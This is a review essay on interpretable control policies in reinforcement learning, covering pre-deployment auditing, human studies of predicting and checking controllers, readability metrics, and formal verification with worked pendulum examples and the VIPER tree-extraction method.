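# What interpretable control policies offer beyond accuracy: auditing before deployment, diagnosing failures, and transfer between systems

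## What a transparent controller is, and the three benefits claimed for it

A control policy, or controller, is the rule that turns measurements of a physical system into commands to its actuators (the motors, valves or jets that act on it). A thermostat, for example, reads a temperature and switches a heater on or off. Engineers call the system under control the plant, whether it is real or simulated, and the plant and controller running together the closed loop. In a closed loop, every command changes the next measurement, so a rule that looks sensible for each individual reading can still make the plant oscillate as the controller reacts to the effects of its own earlier commands.

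Reinforcement learning finds such rules by trial and error. Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026), in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, describe the cycle for the control of fluid flows. The controller receives an observation, which may cover only part of the plant's state, and computes an action. The plant moves to its next state. The simulator then returns a new observation and a number, the reward, that scores the result; in flow control the reward often stands for drag or heat transfer. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less:

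J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], with γ between 0 and 1.

This total, the return, describes little of a policy's behaviour. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) points out that two policies with identical returns may act differently in the same states.

A transparent controller, or interpretable policy, is one whose inputs, structure and constants a person can read directly. Most learned policies are instead neural networks. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained to set the output of an offshore wind farm. It has five inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units each, and more than 67,000 adjustable numbers, none of which means anything to an engineer on its own.

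### A pendulum held upright

A pendulum balanced upside down shows what reading a controller involves. A 1 kg mass sits at the end of a light rod 1 m long, and a motor at the pivot applies a torque u. The controller measures the angle from upright, in radians, and the angular velocity:

u = −k1·angle − k2·angular velocity, with k1 = 15 and k2 = 4.

The constant k1 sets how hard the motor pushes back for a given tilt. Near upright, gravity pulls the pendulum over with about 9.8 N·m per radian, so k1 has to exceed 9.8 for the pendulum to return, and a k1 of 15 leaves a surplus of about 5 N·m per radian. The constant k2 sets how strongly the motor resists movement. Without this resistance or friction, the pendulum would swing back and forth through upright indefinitely. The minus signs make the two torques oppose the measured tilt and velocity.

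The motor can deliver at most 5 N·m. For a pendulum at rest, the law reaches that limit at a tilt of 19 degrees. The torque from gravity exceeds 5 N·m beyond about 31 degrees, so a pendulum released from rest at a greater tilt falls whatever the values of k1 and k2. Working this out requires the plant and the motor limit as well as the formula.

### Readable forms

The pendulum law is linear, meaning that it multiplies each measurement by a constant and adds the results. It has two of the three terms used by the PID controller, the most common industrial controller. Those three terms are proportional to the error, the error accumulated over time, and the error's rate of change, and the controller's command is their sum. Readable controllers have therefore long been the norm in industry. *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning* (Hein, Limmer and Runkler, 2020) cites a 2002 survey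 of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals and paper-making, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers had the PID structure.

Learning can arrive at the same kind of law. Hein and colleagues, at Siemens, used an evolutionary search on 10,000 recorded transitions of a cart that balances a pole, and one result was

force = 6.98·pole angle + 2·pole velocity + cart position + 0.94·cart velocity.

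A classical design method gave gains of 38.8, 10.1, 2.8 and 3.9 for the same four quantities. These gains are all larger, but the two laws weigh angle against angular velocity in nearly the same ratio, 3.8 to one in the classical law and 3.5 to one in the other. Nobody could compare two networks this way by looking at their weights.

A decision tree applies a yes-or-no test to the measurements at each branch and ends in a leaf that gives the command. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) puts a small linear law in each leaf. In its tree for landing a simulated spacecraft, every branch tests a single measurement and every leaf law uses a single one. *Discovering interpretable piecewise nonlinear model predictive control laws via symbolic decision trees* (Mitrai, 2025) allows curved formulas in the leaves. Its tree for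 controlling a chemical reactor splits the concentration range at 0.48, 0.62 and 0.69. Above 0.69 the right command is a constant inflow of 75 litres per minute, but the leaf holds a sum of four terms, three of them with exponentials, that comes to almost exactly 75 across the range. The formula is legible, but a reader would need a calculator to see that it describes a constant.

A sparse formula comes from a search that starts with many candidate terms and keeps only a few. *SINDy-RL* (2024) reduces a neural policy to such a formula with comparable performance and smoother control. Hein and colleagues found one for a cheap physical cart-pole with noisy sensors, where the search could choose among 50 present and past measurements and used five:

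command = 25·angle now − (angle 9 steps ago) / (0.65 + pole velocity 8 steps ago) + cart position 7 steps ago + cart velocity 1 step ago.

The first formula tried on the real pole balanced it. But an engineer reading the formula can see a hazard, because the second term, as printed, grows without limit as the earlier pole velocity approaches −0.65. Finding out whether the pole ever moves at that speed at a bad moment requires studying the closed loop.

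The fourth form is a program that switches between simple laws. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) presents one for the accelerator of a simulated racing car. If the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, the program runs a PID law with a target engine speed of 0.44 on the simulator's scale; otherwise it runs the same law with a target of 0.40. The program reads two of the car's 29 sensors.

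Bosio and Mueller (2024), in *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search*, had a language model write and revise programs for swinging a pendulum up from below. The best program pushes at full torque in whichever direction the pendulum is already moving, then switches to a linear law with gains of 5 and 0.9 within 0.5 radians of upright. This linear law has the same form as the one above. The code that was run reverses the sign of the angle before multiplying by 5, so the torque correctly opposes the tilt. The paper's formula for the program omits this reversal, and under the paper's own equation of motion, the printed formula would push the pendulum over. A reader can find the error with a line of algebra, which is a small example of the checking that a readable controller allows.

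### Learned, copied or explained afterwards

Researchers reach a readable account of a learned policy by different routes, and the differences affect what the account is worth.

The most direct way to get a readable policy is to search only among readable policies, as Hein, Paleja and Bosio and their colleagues do. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 54 works of this kind, against 34 that make a readable copy of an opaque policy. The first figure is somewhat high, because 20 of the 54 works concern policies that divide a task into subtasks, and only 12 of those 20 focus on interpretability. The survey's literature also stops at 2024, before coding agents (language models that write, run and revise software on their own) became a serious way to produce controllers. Garnier and colleagues had such agents write explicit flow controllers, which matched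 or beat the best neural policy on 10 of 13 benchmarks. Wei, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *ControlHarbor*, set a harder test, giving agents one hour to write a controller for a simulated legged robot in a single readable Python file, without neural networks. The agents reached both the target speed and 90% of the neural policy's return in one of nine sessions on a hopping robot, three of nine on a walker and three of nine on a humanoid.

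Distillation trains a simpler policy to imitate a finished one. Verma and colleagues, for example, first train a network and record its commands in a set of situations, then search for the program whose commands in those situations are closest to the network's. The program will make mistakes that the network never makes, such as steering towards a wall, and so will reach situations missing from the record. They therefore run the program, add the situations it meets and the commands the network would give there, and search again, repeating until the reward stops improving. Distillation can also copy policies that aren't networks. Mitrai's tree copies a model predictive controller, which computes each command by solving an optimisation problem over the next several steps. Engineers understand this calculation, but it can be too slow to run in real time.

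An operator can run the copy in place of the original, or keep the original running and consult the copy as a guide. In the second case, the copy's usefulness depends on how often the two agree.

Post hoc explanation describes a network's behaviour without changing the network. Jagtap (2026), in *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control*, lists the usual tools: scores for how much each sensor influences each command, maps that group similar behaviour, and interventions such as silencing one sensor and watching what changes. Jagtap also warns that an explanation is only a model of the policy and may be wrong, and proposes testing it by removing sensors. Removing those the explanation marks as important should make control worse, while removing the others should not. Paleja and colleagues are more critical of post hoc explanation. They argue that an explanation that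 holds near one state may fail elsewhere, which they consider inadequate for avoiding collisions.

Researchers partly decide for themselves what counts as readable. Hein and colleagues openly declare a class of models interpretable and then optimise within it. Bruninx and colleagues also require that a market expert be able to justify each effect in the controller to the grid operator and the owner of the wind farm. An effect that nobody can justify should be removed, even if it is legible. Bosio and Mueller add that an engineer should be able to change the policy and know what the change will do.

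### Three claims

Jagtap's perspective paper, published in October 2026, is about controlling air flows at and above the speed of sound, where failures are expensive. Flutter, a vibration that feeds on the airflow, can damage a wing, and unstart, a breakdown of the flow entering a high-speed engine, can cut the engine's thrust. Jagtap claims three benefits for controllers that people can inspect: engineers can trust and certify them before flight, engineers can trace their failures to a cause, and a policy that encodes the physical mechanism it exploits should work at other speeds, on other shapes and in more accurate simulations.

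The perspective links the three benefits through the features a policy relies on. An explanation can reveal which features of the flow a policy uses, and restricting the policy's form can force it to use features that stay the same when conditions change, such as the position of a shock wave relative to the length of the wing. Such features are the most likely to carry over, and a policy that carries over for a known reason is easier to certify. The argument is coherent, but the paper reports no experiment that compares readable and opaque policies on any of the three benefits. According to its review of the field, even the studies that report good generalisation each cover one kind of change over a limited range, and none shows that a policy learned an invariant law.

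**Confidence before deployment** is the oldest and most widely shared of the claims. Hein and colleagues note that nobody can test a complex industrial system on every input, so some bad commands will escape any test. They add that plant experts are more willing to deploy a learned controller they understand, though they offer no data to support this. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, list explainability among nine obstacles to practical use, arguing that a system's owners and operators need reassurance about what its controller is trying to do. Paleja and colleagues want developers to inspect and verify a policy before it is used on the road.

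For example, a first readable copy of the wind farm's network raised the farm's power target whenever the farm had already delivered more energy than scheduled in the current 15-minute period. That made sense if the surplus was part of a deliberate strategy, but a surplus can also come from a bad wind forecast, in which case the rule would continue the error whatever the grid needed. Bruninx and colleagues saw this in the model and rewrote the term. The resulting controller still cut the farm's imbalance costs by 82%, compared with 93% for the network.

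It is less clear how far such reading can go. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) describes a program for rolling steel in which an expert can check and adjust each decision, such as the rule that slows the rolls when the force passes 70% of the equipment's limit. According to the paper, however, manual inspection does not scale, because one search produces dozens of candidate programs, each with endless combinations of inputs. The paper's best program also contains a "conservative" branch that can never run, which a hurried reviewer might mistake for a working safeguard.

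The claim would be weaker if readable controllers passed review and then misbehaved in the closed loop about as often as networks do. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023) reports something close to this. In a simulated cart-pole task, a search for bad trajectories found one for a symbolic controller that persisted through 2,000 steps and built up a penalty of 37,746, where lower is better. The worst trajectory it found for a deep neural controller scored −306. A symbolic controller can evidently behave badly, but this result doesn't show whether an engineer reading the formula would have noticed the problem.

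**Explanation after failure** has had advocates in robotics and industry for years. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues call it essential to be able to trace an error to its source afterward. Bosio and Mueller say that in safety-critical work engineers must be able to find which building block of a system led to a failure, and that black-box components make this impossible. With the pendulum law, a failure has few possible causes. A fall after a slow drift points to k1 or a biased angle sensor, and a growing oscillation points to k2 or a delay in the loop.

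However, the biased sensor and the delay are faults outside the controller, so reading the control law will not reveal them. The claim that transparent controllers make failures easier to diagnose is also weaker if engineers change the line or constant they identified as the cause and the failure remains, or if engineers with only a neural policy and a good set of interventions find the cause just as quickly.

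**Transfer** is the benefit hardest to attribute to readability itself. Verma and colleagues report that their programs carry over more easily than networks to race tracks absent from training. Garnier and colleagues list transfer among the uses fluid dynamicists can make of explicit controllers, and report successful transfers to harder flow configurations. But the racing program also had far fewer inputs that could cause errors, and Verma and colleagues suggest that the template they imposed on the programs worked as a regulariser, a constraint that stops a learner from fitting quirks of its training data. A small network with the same inputs might have transferred equally well, in which case readability would not explain the result.

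A readable policy that fails on a new plant would be plainer evidence against the claim. Calculation shows that the pendulum law is one such policy. With a 2 kg mass, gravity pulls with 19.6 N·m per radian but k1 supplies only 15, so the pendulum falls even though the law is as readable as before. In simulation, Wei and colleagues re-ran the controllers that had matched the neural policies' return, with changes such as weaker motors. The linear laws for the hopper and the walker failed under almost every change, and all three humanoid controllers failed with weaker motors.

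## Can people predict what a readable controller will do?

Reading a controller before deployment helps only if the auditor can work out what it will do in the states that matter and object where that differs from what it should do. Bruninx and colleagues caught the flaw in their wind farm controller this way, but only because they read the term correctly and thought to check what the controller would do with a bad forecast.

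*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines simulatability as the degree to which a person can correctly predict a model's outputs when given explanations of the model. A readable controller serves as its own explanation, so its simulatability is how well people can predict its behaviour from its text.

### A single command and a whole run

A person can predict a controller's next command by following its rules without understanding them. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained decision trees to imitate neural policies for video games, then asked 50 people which action the tree for *Ms. Pac-Man* would choose in each of four states. In the paper's worked example, the tree chooses action 7 because feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is below 1.97 and feature 11 is below 20.08. The 16 features are numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen, and they have no stated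 meaning, so a participant could trace the path correctly without knowing whether action 7 was sensible. The study also covered only one kind of policy, so it doesn't show that a tree is easier to follow than the alternatives.

An auditor would get further with the same researchers' tree for landing a simulated spacecraft, because its inputs are physical quantities. One path fires the main engine when the craft is falling faster than 0.1 and its angular velocity is at most 0.02, on the simulator's scales. An engineer can see the sense of braking a fall. The engineer can also ask why a craft spinning fast in the negative direction, which passes the same test, should get the same command. (The printed tree stops at three levels, and the full tree may treat that case differently.)

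Predicting a whole run is harder. Take the pendulum law from the previous section, with its motor limit of 5 N·m, and suppose the pendulum is 20 degrees from upright and moving outward. The law's output exceeds 5 N·m, so the motor pushes back at its limit. If the outward speed is 0.5 radians per second, the pendulum stops before 31 degrees, the angle beyond which gravity's torque exceeds the motor's, and then returns. At 0.6 radians per second, it passes 31 degrees and falls. The motor applies the same torque in both cases while the pendulum moves outward, so an auditor could predict those commands correctly and still not know which pendulum falls. Finding the dividing speed, about 0.55 radians per second, requires an energy calculation using the mass, rod length and motor limit, none of which appears in the control law.

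Predicting a run generally means applying the rule, working out how the plant responds, and applying the rule again to the new measurements. For a controller that acts 50 times a second, predicting ten seconds takes 500 such rounds, and a small error in an early round can change all the later ones. An auditor also has to consider more than one run, since the usual question is whether any plausible run ends badly.

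### Checking rules against a goal

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well people answer a question of this kind about formal specifications, which state in mathematical logic what a system must do. The specifications were in signal temporal logic, whose formulas attach conditions to periods of time. A typical clause requires a quantity z to stay below 1.69 from time step 470 to 491. Roboticists often describe such formulas as interpretable, because every symbol and number has a defined meaning.

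The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid. A blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into red agents, which never moved. Participants saw a starting position and a specification that limited what the blue team could do, and had to decide whether blue was certain to win. They had three possible answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
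- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan that satisfies it lets blue lose.

Each of the 62 participants judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. Each case presented the specification as a raw formula, indented English text or a decision tree. The formulas were short by engineering standards, with 17 to 49 symbols. Participants first received instructions and practice questions with feedback. Siu and colleagues paid them for each correct answer and added a bonus for the best score.

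Participants got 45% of the cases right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, compared with 33% for random guessing among three answers. Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so a participant who approved every one would have scored about 50%, slightly above the actual average.

Participants were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but wrong more often than right about specifications that allowed blue to lose, and both effects were large. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. They suggest that participants may have stopped once they found one winning plan, instead of searching for a losing one. An auditor who works this way will approve a controller after imagining a single good run, even if the controller can also fail.

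Participants were only slightly more confident when they were right, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods were highly confident throughout, and their confidence did not detectably differ between right and wrong answers. Familiarity correlated modestly with higher scores (0.28), but scores within this group varied widely. Participants preferred the English text, but accuracy did not detectably differ among the three formats, which suggests that unfamiliar symbols were not the main obstacle.

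Siu and colleagues also searched for papers published between 2012 and 2022 and found 25 that claimed temporal logic is interpretable. None had tested the claim on people other than the authors, and only three cited any social science to support it.

Judging a single run seems to be easier. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers whether a given sequence of states satisfied a formula in linear temporal logic, a related language. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment, though the simpler yes-or-no format and the participants' training may explain part of the gap. Even so, in one round of the survey people did not reliably recognise sequences that broke the formula. Greenman and colleagues began their project after a talk on robot planning in which neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew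 the logic, noticed a mistake in the speaker's introduction to it.

None of this measures how well people audit controllers. A specification permits many plans, and the participants had to consider all of them. A deterministic controller that starts from a known state in a known plant produces just one run, which an auditor can watch in a simulator instead of imagining. An auditor who considers different starting states, gusts of wind or faulty sensors must again think about every case, but tools can help with that, and the participants had none. The experiment also didn't compare the specifications with an opaque alternative. Most of the participants had little background in formal methods, and the task was new to all of them. Siu and colleagues decline to extend the result to validating real robots.

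The bias towards approval seems to be the part of the result most likely to hold in other settings. Earlier experiments found it among computer scientists trained in another specification language, and psychologists have long known that people process negative information more slowly than positive. Siu and colleagues propose showing reviewers several specifications and asking which one is valid, which could reduce the bias because reviewers could no longer approve everything. They also suggest showing example runs beside the rule and training reviewers to look for broken rules, as auditors and quality inspectors learn to do.

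### When structure and examples help

Luo and Liu (2024), in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic*, got better results by splitting one long formula into levels. Suppose a robot arm must place a circle, then a diamond and a star in either order, then a heart. The top level gives the order of the three stages, and the level below describes what happens in each. The single long formula lists all four pick-and-place tasks together and adds constraints, such as not picking up the heart until the star is in place.

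Participants saw a formula and chose the matching description from four in plain English. They were right 86.3% of the time with layered formulas and 65.0% with flat ones, and took an average of 47.1 seconds with layered formulas and 78.3 with flat ones. These figures cover only 20 people. Luo and Liu recruited 25 and excluded five for low accuracy, which probably raised both percentages. The flat and layered formulas were also not strictly equivalent, so some of the gain may come from details that the layered ones left out. Participants also only had to recognise what a formula was about. Someone can recognise the sorting task in a formula and still miss an unwanted plan that the formula allows, which was the most common kind of error among Siu and colleagues' participants.

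Other researchers have taught people to predict a policy without showing them its rule. In *Interactively Explaining Robot Policies to Humans in Integrated Virtual and Physical Training Environments* (Qian and Unhelkar, 2024), 24 people watched a robot sort blocks. An algorithm picked some informative examples, and participants could also set up their own scenes. After about 50 simulated examples from a task with some 80,000 possible states, they predicted the robot's behaviour in familiar situations with 97% accuracy. A group that also watched the physical robot scored 100%.

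Accuracy fell in out-of-distribution (OOD) situations, which differed from those the robot was designed for. These included two objects in one place, unexpected objects and changed lighting. The two groups scored 75% and 81% in these situations, a difference that could easily be chance. The robot also followed a simple policy of picking up tall red blocks first, then tall green, small red and small green. People can evidently infer a rule like that from watching. A controller that combines eight measurements with fractional weights would presumably be much harder to learn this way.

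Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, asked people to decide when to take over from a simulated driver. The researchers built the driver to perform badly only in the leftmost lane. Each of the 160 participants watched five recorded drives, then looked at pairs of paused scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would take control. Participants who saw recordings that an algorithm had selected to be informative about the policy did better than those who saw a poorer selection (p = 0.02). Everyone saw recordings, so the result shows that the choice of examples matters, but not how much examples help overall.

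*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes a test on a real vehicle. The team replaced the last layer of a driving network with one that makes its choices through named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", and displayed those concepts to a safety driver on a closed course. The car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. The display showed that the network had detected a stopped vehicle that wasn't there. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped at the same spot.

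The display also changed what the driver did. As the car approached a cyclist, the cyclist concept stayed below 1%, and over several runs the driver began to engage self-driving at lower speeds. This caution was justified, because the network was ignoring the cyclist and only the rule-based backup was stopping the car. In a follow-up online study of 120 people, those who saw the concept explanations agreed less with the driver's mistaken accounts than those who saw generic explanations (average ratings of 3.37 and 5.46). This difference shows that people believed the explanations, but it is weaker evidence that they could predict what the car would do next.

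People in the block-sorting, driving and self-driving car studies improved their predictions by watching examples or by seeing a few named concepts on top of an otherwise opaque network. None of them read a complete policy. Advocates of transparent controllers therefore need to show that reading the policy improves predictions more than these methods do, and none of these experiments makes that comparison.

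### Catching a transparent model's mistakes

A person can understand a rule and still fail to notice when it goes wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this, with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions, and in most of the experiments the model had either two inputs or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

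The transparent two-input model was clearly the easiest to simulate. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and people could apply that to a new apartment. The transparent eight-input model was harder to simulate than even the opaque versions. Showing people how a model works can apparently make them worse at predicting its output if there is too much to take in.

The researchers then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced. In the first two experiments, people who could see the coefficients corrected the price less than people who could not. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. In the fourth, it returned among people who received no warning, but was not detectable among those who saw a message pointing out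 the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the coefficients overloaded people and drew their attention away from the apartment. The warning result is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and their estimates didn't affect the next apartment, whereas a controller's command changes the next measurement. The experiments still bear on how an organisation should use a readable controller. The participants resembled operators, who see one case at a time and have to decide whether to follow the model. The researchers acted as auditors when they read the coefficients, saw that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and built unusual apartments to exploit this. They note that this analysis would have been harder with an opaque model. So transparency helped the researchers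 find a fault in advance, but in three of the four experiments it hindered the participants using the model.

The third experiment also suggests a simple precaution. Auditors can write down what the controller ought to do in each test state before reading what it will do. None of these studies has tried this with a control policy.

### Measuring readability without people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers who compare many policies usually rely on a substitute. A common one is the number of parts in a policy. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) counts the leaves in a tree. It reports that some pruning did not reduce reward but further pruning hurt performance, and that controlled user studies are still needed to find out whether pruning makes the trees easier to understand. Another substitute is a language model that takes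 the place of the human reader. Such simulators can bypass the explanations, as the full title of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* states, so a correct prediction is weak evidence that the explanation would help a person.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, developed the most systematic substitute of this kind. They build on the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's distinction between working out one action and reading the whole policy. A tree with a hundred leaves takes a long time to read in full, but working out one action means following only one path through it. They therefore use the time a computer takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of working it out by hand, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it.

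The measures make sense only if every policy is in the same form. Ordinary software hides a policy's arithmetic behind a single command, and a large network can run quickly because the computer does many multiplications at once. Kohler and colleagues "unfold" each policy into plain Python that performs one simple operation after another. Their example is a linear policy for an underpowered car that has to climb out of a valley. Unfolded, it computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

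- push left: 0.969·position − 30.830·velocity + 0.575
- do nothing: −0.205·position + 22.592·velocity − 0.63
- push right: −0.763·position + 8.237·velocity + 0.054

A reader can work through this by hand. Near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5, a car rolling left at 0.02 gets scores of 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the policy pushes left. If the car is rolling right at the same speed, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, and the policy pushes right. Both times it pushes in the direction the car is already moving, which builds up the speed needed for the climb. A reader can get the action from the scores alone, but has to know something about the valley to see why the action is good.

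Kohler and colleagues applied the method to roughly 40,000 policies, all distilled from existing neural networks. About 35,000 were for simple control problems such as balancing a pole, 5,000 for simulated robots, and 400 for Atari games, where the inputs were object positions instead of pixels. Each was a linear policy, a small neural network, an ordinary decision tree, or an oblique tree, which tests a weighted sum of measurements at each branch.

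Without unfolding, policies of the same type got almost the same readability score whatever their size, which contradicts earlier user studies in which people found some trees more readable than others. With unfolding, trees scored as more readable than networks when readability was measured by the time needed to choose an action, but when it was measured by program size, a small network could score better than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

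The trade-off between readability and performance varied by task. For landing a spacecraft, Kohler and colleagues could make the policy more readable up to a point without losing reward, and a small neural network gave the best compromise. For the game *Pong*, a tree did best, and only policies above a certain level of readability solved the game. None of the copies solved *Seaquest*, which has 180 input values. The number of inputs was the strongest predictor of how readable a policy would be, accounting for 81% of the predictive weight in a statistical model of action time and 36% in a model of program size.

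These results support only the claim that a simpler policy can match the reward of the network it copies on some tasks. On the simulated robots and the Atari games, the copies on average performed much worse than the originals. The comparison also depends on what counts as solving a task, and Kohler and colleagues lowered some of the standard thresholds they considered too strict. For a hopping robot, they required a reward of 2,000 instead of 3,800, partly because one of the available expert networks reached only 2,200.

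More importantly, the two measures may not reflect what people can do. Kohler and colleagues checked that the rankings agreed with earlier user studies, mostly of models that classify data, and with the time needed to verify networks formally, but they did not test the measures on new participants. A computer's effort is also only a rough guide to a person's. A processor can easily multiply 30.830 by 0.02 or check whether a speed is above zero, but most people find the second task much easier.

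Both measures also leave out what the inputs mean. The *Ms. Pac-Man* tree, with its 16 unnamed features, could score as well as a tree of the same shape that tests speed and altitude. The measures can also penalise harmless length. Mitrai's reactor leaf, for example, would look complicated even though its exponentials add up to a constant.

The time for a single action also doesn't capture the work of predicting a run. Kohler and colleagues recognise that an operator might read the policy many times before an episode ends, and they also measured the total time over whole episodes. They found the same trade-offs. But this total counts only the controller's calculations and leaves out the plant's response, which determined what happened to the pendulum at 20 degrees. On some tasks, the length of an episode also depends on the policy, so a controller that finishes sooner will look more readable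 by this measure even if its rule is no easier to follow.

The experiments with people give further reason for caution. In Siu and colleagues' study, neither the length of a specification nor its nesting depth had a detectable effect on accuracy, though the range was narrow and there was a slight trend towards more errors on complex specifications. In the apartment experiments, a model with fewer inputs was easier to simulate when people could see its coefficients, but the number of inputs had no strong effect on whether they caught its mistakes. Size and speed may indicate how much work it takes to calculate a command, but not whether the command is right. For example, Bosio and Mueller's pendulum program would score almost the same on both measures if the sign of the angle were reversed.

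## Proving properties of a controller before it is used

Siu and colleagues suspected that their participants approved bad specifications because they found one winning plan and stopped looking. A proof, by contrast, has to cover every case. Formal verification means proving that a policy, or a model of the closed loop, has a stated property. Advocates often list it as an advantage of readable controllers, arguing that it is easier to prove things about a short formula or a small tree than about a network.

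### What a proof needs

A proof about a closed loop needs a policy, a model of the plant, and a property stated precisely enough to check. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, distinguish verification from falsification, which searches for an input that makes the system break the property. Falsification is good at finding bugs, but failing to find any doesn't prove that none exist. The earlier search that found a bad 2,000-step run for a symbolic cart-pole controller was falsification.

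The pendulum law is simple enough to verify by hand. The policy is again u = −k1·angle − k2·angular velocity, and the model is Newton's law for the same pendulum without friction:

angular acceleration = 9.81·sin(angle) + u.

The property is that the pendulum returns to upright after a small push. Near upright, the sine of the angle almost equals the angle, so the closed loop becomes

angular acceleration + k2·angular velocity + (k1 − 9.81)·angle = 0.

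This is the equation of a damped spring. Its motion dies away exactly when k2 is above 0 and k1 is above 9.81, which confirms the earlier interpretation of the two constants. With k1 = 15 and k2 = 4, the swings shrink by about 86% every second.

This calculation doesn't say how small the push has to be. Engineers usually answer that with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls as the plant moves, much like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. One that works here is

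V = ½·(angular velocity)² + ½·k1·angle² − 9.81·(1 − cos(angle)).

If k1 is above 9.81, V is positive except when the pendulum is upright and still. Its rate of change is −k2·(angular velocity)², so V never rises, and the pendulum can settle only upright. With unlimited motor torque, the pendulum would therefore return upright from any tilt.

The real motor can supply at most 5 N·m, and the proof holds only while the control law commands no more than that. The proof covers releases from rest at up to about 16 degrees, because they stay inside this safe region. The pendulum actually recovers from up to 31 degrees, as found earlier, but this proof doesn't show that it recovers between 16 and 31 degrees. Gaps like this are common in verification, so failing to prove that a controller is safe is weak evidence that it is unsafe.

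A correct proof can also mislead if the model is wrong. The law fails with a 2 kg mass, as calculated earlier. It also fails if more than about 0.22 seconds pass between a measurement and the resulting torque, because the motor then responds to a tilt that has already changed. In both cases the algebra above is still correct, but it no longer describes the actual pendulum. A proof can also address the wrong property. This one concerns only angle and velocity, so an engineer could not use it to check whether the motor might overheat.

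### VIPER: turning a network into a tree

Learned policies are usually too complicated for a calculation by hand. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, proposed to copy a neural policy into a decision tree and prove things about the tree. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

1. Train a neural policy, the teacher, by ordinary reinforcement learning. Besides choosing actions, the teacher has to estimate the total reward that would follow each possible action.
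2. Run the teacher, recording the states it visits and the action it takes in each.
3. Train a tree on a sample of this record, drawing states more often if a wrong action there would be expensive.
4. Run the tree, and add the states it reaches to the record, labelled with the action the teacher would have taken.
5. Train a new tree on the larger record. Repeat many times and keep the tree that performs best.

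Verma and colleagues' 2018 method also collected states from the student's own runs. VIPER's main addition is to weight each state by the teacher's expected reward from that state minus its expected reward after the worst available action. In pole balancing, a state gets a high weight if the pole is about to fall, because the wrong push ends the run, and a low weight if the pole is nearly upright, because a push in either direction reduces the expected reward only slightly.

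Bastani and colleagues constructed an example in which minimising the number of disagreements with the teacher selects the worse of two policies. The selected policy disagrees at only one step, but it misses the goal and earns nothing. The other disagrees at almost every step but reaches a different goal worth nearly as much as the teacher's.

The weighting produced much smaller trees. Bastani and colleagues tested it on the Atari game *Pong*, using object positions and speeds as inputs instead of pixels. After 80 rounds with 10 recorded runs in each, the tree had 769 nodes and matched the teacher's perfect score of 21. Without the weighting, a tree needed 7,967 nodes to reach that score.

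### Turning a tree into a question for a solver

In an ordinary decision tree, a chain of tests leads to each leaf, such as whether the ball is left of some point. Each test is a linear inequality in one variable, so the states that lead to a given leaf form a box. If the plant's motion is also linear within each box, an engineer can describe the whole closed loop as a list of rules of the form "if the state is in this region, the next state is this linear function of it".

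Bastani and colleagues did this for a simplified *Pong* with a paddle at the bottom of the screen and a ball that moves in straight lines and loses no speed when it bounces. They wanted to prove that the paddle never misses. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves vertically by at least one unit per step, so a ball that starts in the top half should be back there within 40 steps. If it always is, the same argument applies again, and the proof covers a game of any length.

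They gave the opposite statement to Z3, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. The statement was that a ball could start in the top half, follow the rules for 40 steps and fail to come back up. If no solution exists, the controller is correct for all the infinitely many starting states. If one exists, Z3 returns it as a counterexample.

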